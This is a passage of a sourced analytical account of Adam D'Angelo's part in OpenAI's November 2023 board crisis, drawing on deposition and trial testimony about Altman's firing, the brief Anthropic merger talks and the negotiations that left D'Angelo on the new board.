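Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), the other major book on the period, draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of the book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, also describes Murati taking problems with Altman's management to the board, and later being the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. This supports the part of the sequence that involves Murati, but adds nothing specific about D'Angelo. Hagey's phrase "each of the independent board members" includes D'Angelo but doesn't specify what he heard or how he answered.

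### Who wanted Altman dismissed

When Molo asked Sutskever what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He told Eddy that he had been considering it for at least a year, but rejected the word "planning" because termination had not been feasible for most of that time.

Sutskever said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After the departures of 2023, the only possible majority without Altman and Brockman was Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. This implies that Sutskever already saw D'Angelo as someone who might vote against Altman, or at least would not automatically protect him. Sutskever's assessment does not show that D'Angelo had made up his mind.

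In the published pages, nobody asks who first proposed dismissal to the other directors. Eddy asked how long Sutskever had been planning to "propose removal", which implies that he made the proposal, and Sutskever objected only to the part about planning. This is thin evidence, but it points to Sutskever rather than D'Angelo as the first to propose dismissal. Farrow and Marantz also report that Sutskever told an unnamed fellow director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button".

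Reports of Sutskever's trial testimony on 11 May 2026 differ on what he did during that year. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. Bloomberg Government reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. If Reuters is right, D'Angelo was asking for evidence that largely existed already, but if Sutskever had only been thinking, the request may have led him to document his complaints. The deposition fits Bloomberg's version better, since Sutskever said there that he had considered the matter for a year and collected screenshots after the directors asked. He could also have kept some material all along and added to it later.

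The four directors were not united even in the autumn of 2023. Sutskever testified that he found Toner's October paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure from the board with Altman, and "at least at one point" supported it. By then, according to Hagey's dates, he had already gone to Toner with his worries about Altman. He may have meant what he told Altman or may have been avoiding suspicion, and Eddy did not ask which. D'Angelo was therefore dealing with a colleague who wanted Altman out but had also supported removing a director whose vote was needed to do it.

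### The "rushed" process

Eddy asked Sutskever whether, looking back, the process had been correct. He replied that it "was rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". WIRED reported that he repeated both criticisms at the trial and added that his colleagues had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

Inexperience is an odd explanation in D'Angelo's case, because he had been a chief executive for fourteen years and an OpenAI director for five. He may never have removed a chief executive before, but Sutskever did not say which directors he meant.

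The Decoder gives another explanation for the speed. It says that D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever agreed the dismissal had to be quick and take Altman by surprise, because they feared what he would do if he found out. Sutskever gave the same reason for hiding the memo. On this account, the haste was partly deliberate and Sutskever had agreed to it, so his later criticism applies to himself as much as to D'Angelo.

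Sutskever's more useful testimony concerns what the directors did with the memo. In it he had suggested that they talk to people including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had named others who saw the events he described. When Eddy asked whether anyone had followed up, Sutskever said he didn't know. He had not spoken to the people she asked about because "it didn't occur to me", and he did not recall discussing it with other directors.

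D'Angelo asked for screenshots, but no witness has described him interviewing anyone on Sutskever's list, and WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted without a full inquiry. Sutskever did not say, however, that D'Angelo checked nothing. D'Angelo could have called McGrew without telling Sutskever, and the independent directors often talked among themselves. They also did some checking of their own. According to Zvi's summary, Toner found that the safety board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements Altman had listed.

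Murati, who had supplied most of those documents, also criticized the board. Lopatto reported that she testified it "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Her criticism applies to D'Angelo as one of the four, but like Sutskever's, it does not identify anything he individually did wrong.

Eddy asked more pointed questions about two other directors, Toner and McCauley. She asked how often they came to board meetings in person, where they lived, how well they knew OpenAI's operations and whether Sutskever considered them experts in AI safety. He did not think Toner had attended every meeting in person, could not confirm whether McCauley had, and said both "seemed to have some familiarity" with the company's operations. Eddy asked nothing similar about D'Angelo on the published pages, though she may have done so elsewhere in the deposition. Readers therefore cannot use the published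 testimony to compare how diligent the three directors were.

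## After the firing: the Anthropic talks and D'Angelo's continued seat

With Altman and Brockman off the board, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had to find someone to run OpenAI. Within a day or two they were talking to Anthropic about a merger. Most of what we know about those talks comes from Sutskever's deposition, in which he described the other directors' attitude without naming D'Angelo.

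### The merger proposal

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, brought up Anthropic after finishing with the memo. Sutskever said that Anthropic had proposed to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". He dated the proposal to Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday. He had heard about it from Toner on a call with the other directors, and then joined a second call with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, his sister Daniela and at least one other person. He said that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, though he didn't know what these were, and that the discussions continued only "extremely briefly".

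He was "very unhappy" about the proposal. When Eddy asked him why, he said only that he did not want the merger. She asked whether the other directors had been supportive, and he answered, "They were a lot more supportive, yes." When she asked whether that was true of all of them, he said that "at the very least, none were unsupportive." He could not say definitely whether anyone had argued for the merger, but he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

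Both of Sutskever's answers cover D'Angelo, but only the first describes him as supporting the merger. The second means only that he did not oppose it, which would also be true of a director who asked a few questions or waited to hear Anthropic's terms. In the first answer, Sutskever was comparing his colleagues with himself, and he was so unhappy that mild curiosity could have looked to him like a lot of support.

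D'Angelo's view mattered because only four directors were left. With Sutskever opposed, a majority for the merger would have needed D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Even the three of them might not have been able to complete it. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over any merger. If Microsoft still had those rights in 2023, it could have blocked the deal, which may have been one of the practical obstacles.

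Eddy had led up to the subject by asking about Toner's connections. Toner and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In the published pages, Eddy asked nothing comparable about D'Angelo, although Quora was an Anthropic customer through Poe. That relationship would be a poor motive for wanting a merger, because Poe also used OpenAI's models and a customer does not usually gain when two competing suppliers merge.

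### Toner's denial

After the transcript came out, Toner disputed it in a social media post quoted by Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. She wrote that she was not the one who made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection "that board members other than him were supportive" of a merger. She did not name D'Angelo, but he was one of those other board members, so both Sutskever's recollection and her denial of it include him.

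Marketing AI Institute also reports that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, which overstates his testimony. He said he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

Toner's deposition is closer to Sutskever's testimony than her post was. She said that the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A director can consider an option without supporting it, and Sutskever, who did not want this one, may have mistaken consideration for support. His weaker answer, that nobody was unsupportive, is compatible with her testimony.

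Both witnesses had a personal interest in how the events were described. Toner was responding to a suggestion that she had tried to hand OpenAI to a rival. Sutskever still owned a large stake in OpenAI, and he described himself as the only director who resisted. Based on their accounts, D'Angelo probably did not object, but the two disagree about whether he did more than that.

Press reports from the time give a different account of who approached whom. An agency story carried by TechCentral (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter, who said that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies. He declined both. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* describes the proposed merger as part of an effort to persuade him to take the job. If so, a director could have been open to a merger mainly as a way to recruit a new chief executive.

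Neither the testimony nor these reports identify who arranged the call, and there is no good reason to attribute the approach to D'Angelo. Toner says that it wasn't her, and Sutskever opposed the whole idea, but this narrows the possibilities to McCauley and D'Angelo only if a director made the first contact. Anthropic may have done so, as Sutskever allowed, or a lawyer, an executive or a mutual acquaintance may have put the two sides in touch.

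### Bargaining over Altman's return

The directors were apparently talking to Altman that same weekend. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning to ask if he was free, Altman replied that he was on a board call, according to GeekWire. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion.

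D'Angelo and the other directors were in a weak position because Altman had somewhere to go and most of the staff were ready to follow him. Field and Lopatto reported Murati's testimony that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that Nadella met the board. Sutskever described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. He said Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought it definitely would not be at that point. He did not mention any reply from D'Angelo.

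There is little evidence of what D'Angelo did as a negotiator. Murati discussed rehiring Altman with him on the Sunday, so he was at least one of the directors the executives dealt with. The technology publication The Information ran an article about him headlined "The Quiet Silicon Valley Insider Complicating Sam Altman's Return". The headline suggests he was holding out for something, but it is thin evidence and does not show what he wanted. In the text messages of Tuesday 21 November, Shear, the new interim chief executive, is talking to the remaining directors. GeekWire quotes no message from D'Angelo.

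The plan for the new board changed during that Tuesday. At one point Altman thought things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Nadella asked whether it would still be Summers, one other person and "you three", which suggests Altman expected a seat at that point. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were "still up in air".

Altman and Microsoft's executives then discussed more than a dozen candidates. The names became public when Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella about the thread at trial. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella admitted on the stand that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because they had ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported.

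Altman eventually proposed a board of three: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected to Summers, calling him "so mercurial" and "too risky". Altman answered, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. He was replying to a complaint about Summers, so we can't infer his opinion of D'Angelo from the remark.

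In GeekWire's account, nobody in the thread objected to D'Angelo. This is a little surprising, since the executives had been rejecting people for their links to Microsoft's competitors, and Poe offered Anthropic's models. They may have found him acceptable, or felt they had no say over a director who was already on the board.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore his suggestions. When one of Musk's lawyers asked why he had not suggested anyone with a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up. His "amateur city" remark about the old board applies to D'Angelo as much as to the three directors who left. Yet on the night of the settlement, Nadella publicly welcomed a three-member board that included D'Angelo. He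 may have blamed D'Angelo less than the others, or thought that two experienced newcomers were enough.

### Why D'Angelo stayed

People who describe the end of the crisis tend to forget that D'Angelo, one of the four directors, stayed on the board. Molo put it to Sutskever that "the board agreed to resign and restore Sam Altman", and Sutskever said yes. Zilis told the jury that she had been concerned about the directors who voted for the ouster being "expelled".

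Nobody has reported that D'Angelo changed his mind about Altman, though that could explain why he stayed. Sutskever did change sides. In later testimony, published by Heath, a lawyer asked him why he had withdrawn his support for the firing, and he answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." D'Angelo accepted a settlement that brought Altman back, but he could have done that without regretting his vote. If he believed the executives' warning, taking Altman back was the way to save the company, whether or not Altman had been honest with the board.

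The evidence for a compromise is stronger. In April 2023 Altman had told the board that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. Seven months later he proposed D'Angelo for a board that would have power over Altman's job, which looks much more like a concession than a preference. Altman also gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation. The old directors gave up three of their four seats and let Altman return as chief executive.

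Smith's objection to Summers also suggests that Smith, who was close to the negotiations, still regarded D'Angelo as an opponent of Altman on the day the parties settled. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he warned Altman. On a board of three, this makes most sense if Smith expected Taylor to side with Altman and D'Angelo to side against him, leaving Summers with the deciding vote. But Smith may only have meant that Summers was unpredictable.

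To keep his seat as part of a compromise, D'Angelo only had to be acceptable to both sides, even if Altman did not trust him and Toner and McCauley did not see him as their representative.

Toner and McCauley may still have wanted a representative on the board. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman. Both therefore had reasons to want D'Angelo to stay, and he could tell Taylor and Summers firsthand what the old board had seen. But in the excerpts Heath published, neither says that she asked for this or that D'Angelo agreed to speak for the departing directors.

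The terms would also have left him little power to protect the old board's concerns. Altman's proposal gave the investigation to Taylor, and the two newcomers could outvote D'Angelo whenever they agreed. Compromise is the most likely of the three explanations. Continuity may have been part of the bargain if the old directors asked to keep one of their members on the board in return for resigning, but no published testimony confirms that they did.

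D'Angelo remains on OpenAI's board, but Summers, one of the two people who joined him, resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In November 2026, D'Angelo stepped down as Quora's chief executive, handing the job to John Peacock, and became executive chair. This loosens the connection with Poe that Altman complained about in 2023, but D'Angelo still chairs the company that owns it.

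### D'Angelo's own account

D'Angelo has apparently never given a public explanation of his vote, his view of the merger or his decision to stay. He did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment in November 2023, according to TechCentral. Heath does not name him among the people whose depositions the court unsealed in January 2026, but that list was incomplete, and D'Angelo may have given a deposition that is still sealed.

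The closest thing to a statement from D'Angelo is the board's announcement of the dismissal. He was one of the four directors responsible for it, but they issued it collectively, before the Anthropic talks and the negotiations over the new board began.

D'Angelo's silence is easy to understand. He is a director of OpenAI, which Musk was suing for most of the period since 2024, and anything he said about the dismissal could have become evidence. Because Musk has promised to appeal, D'Angelo has a reason to stay quiet for some time yet.
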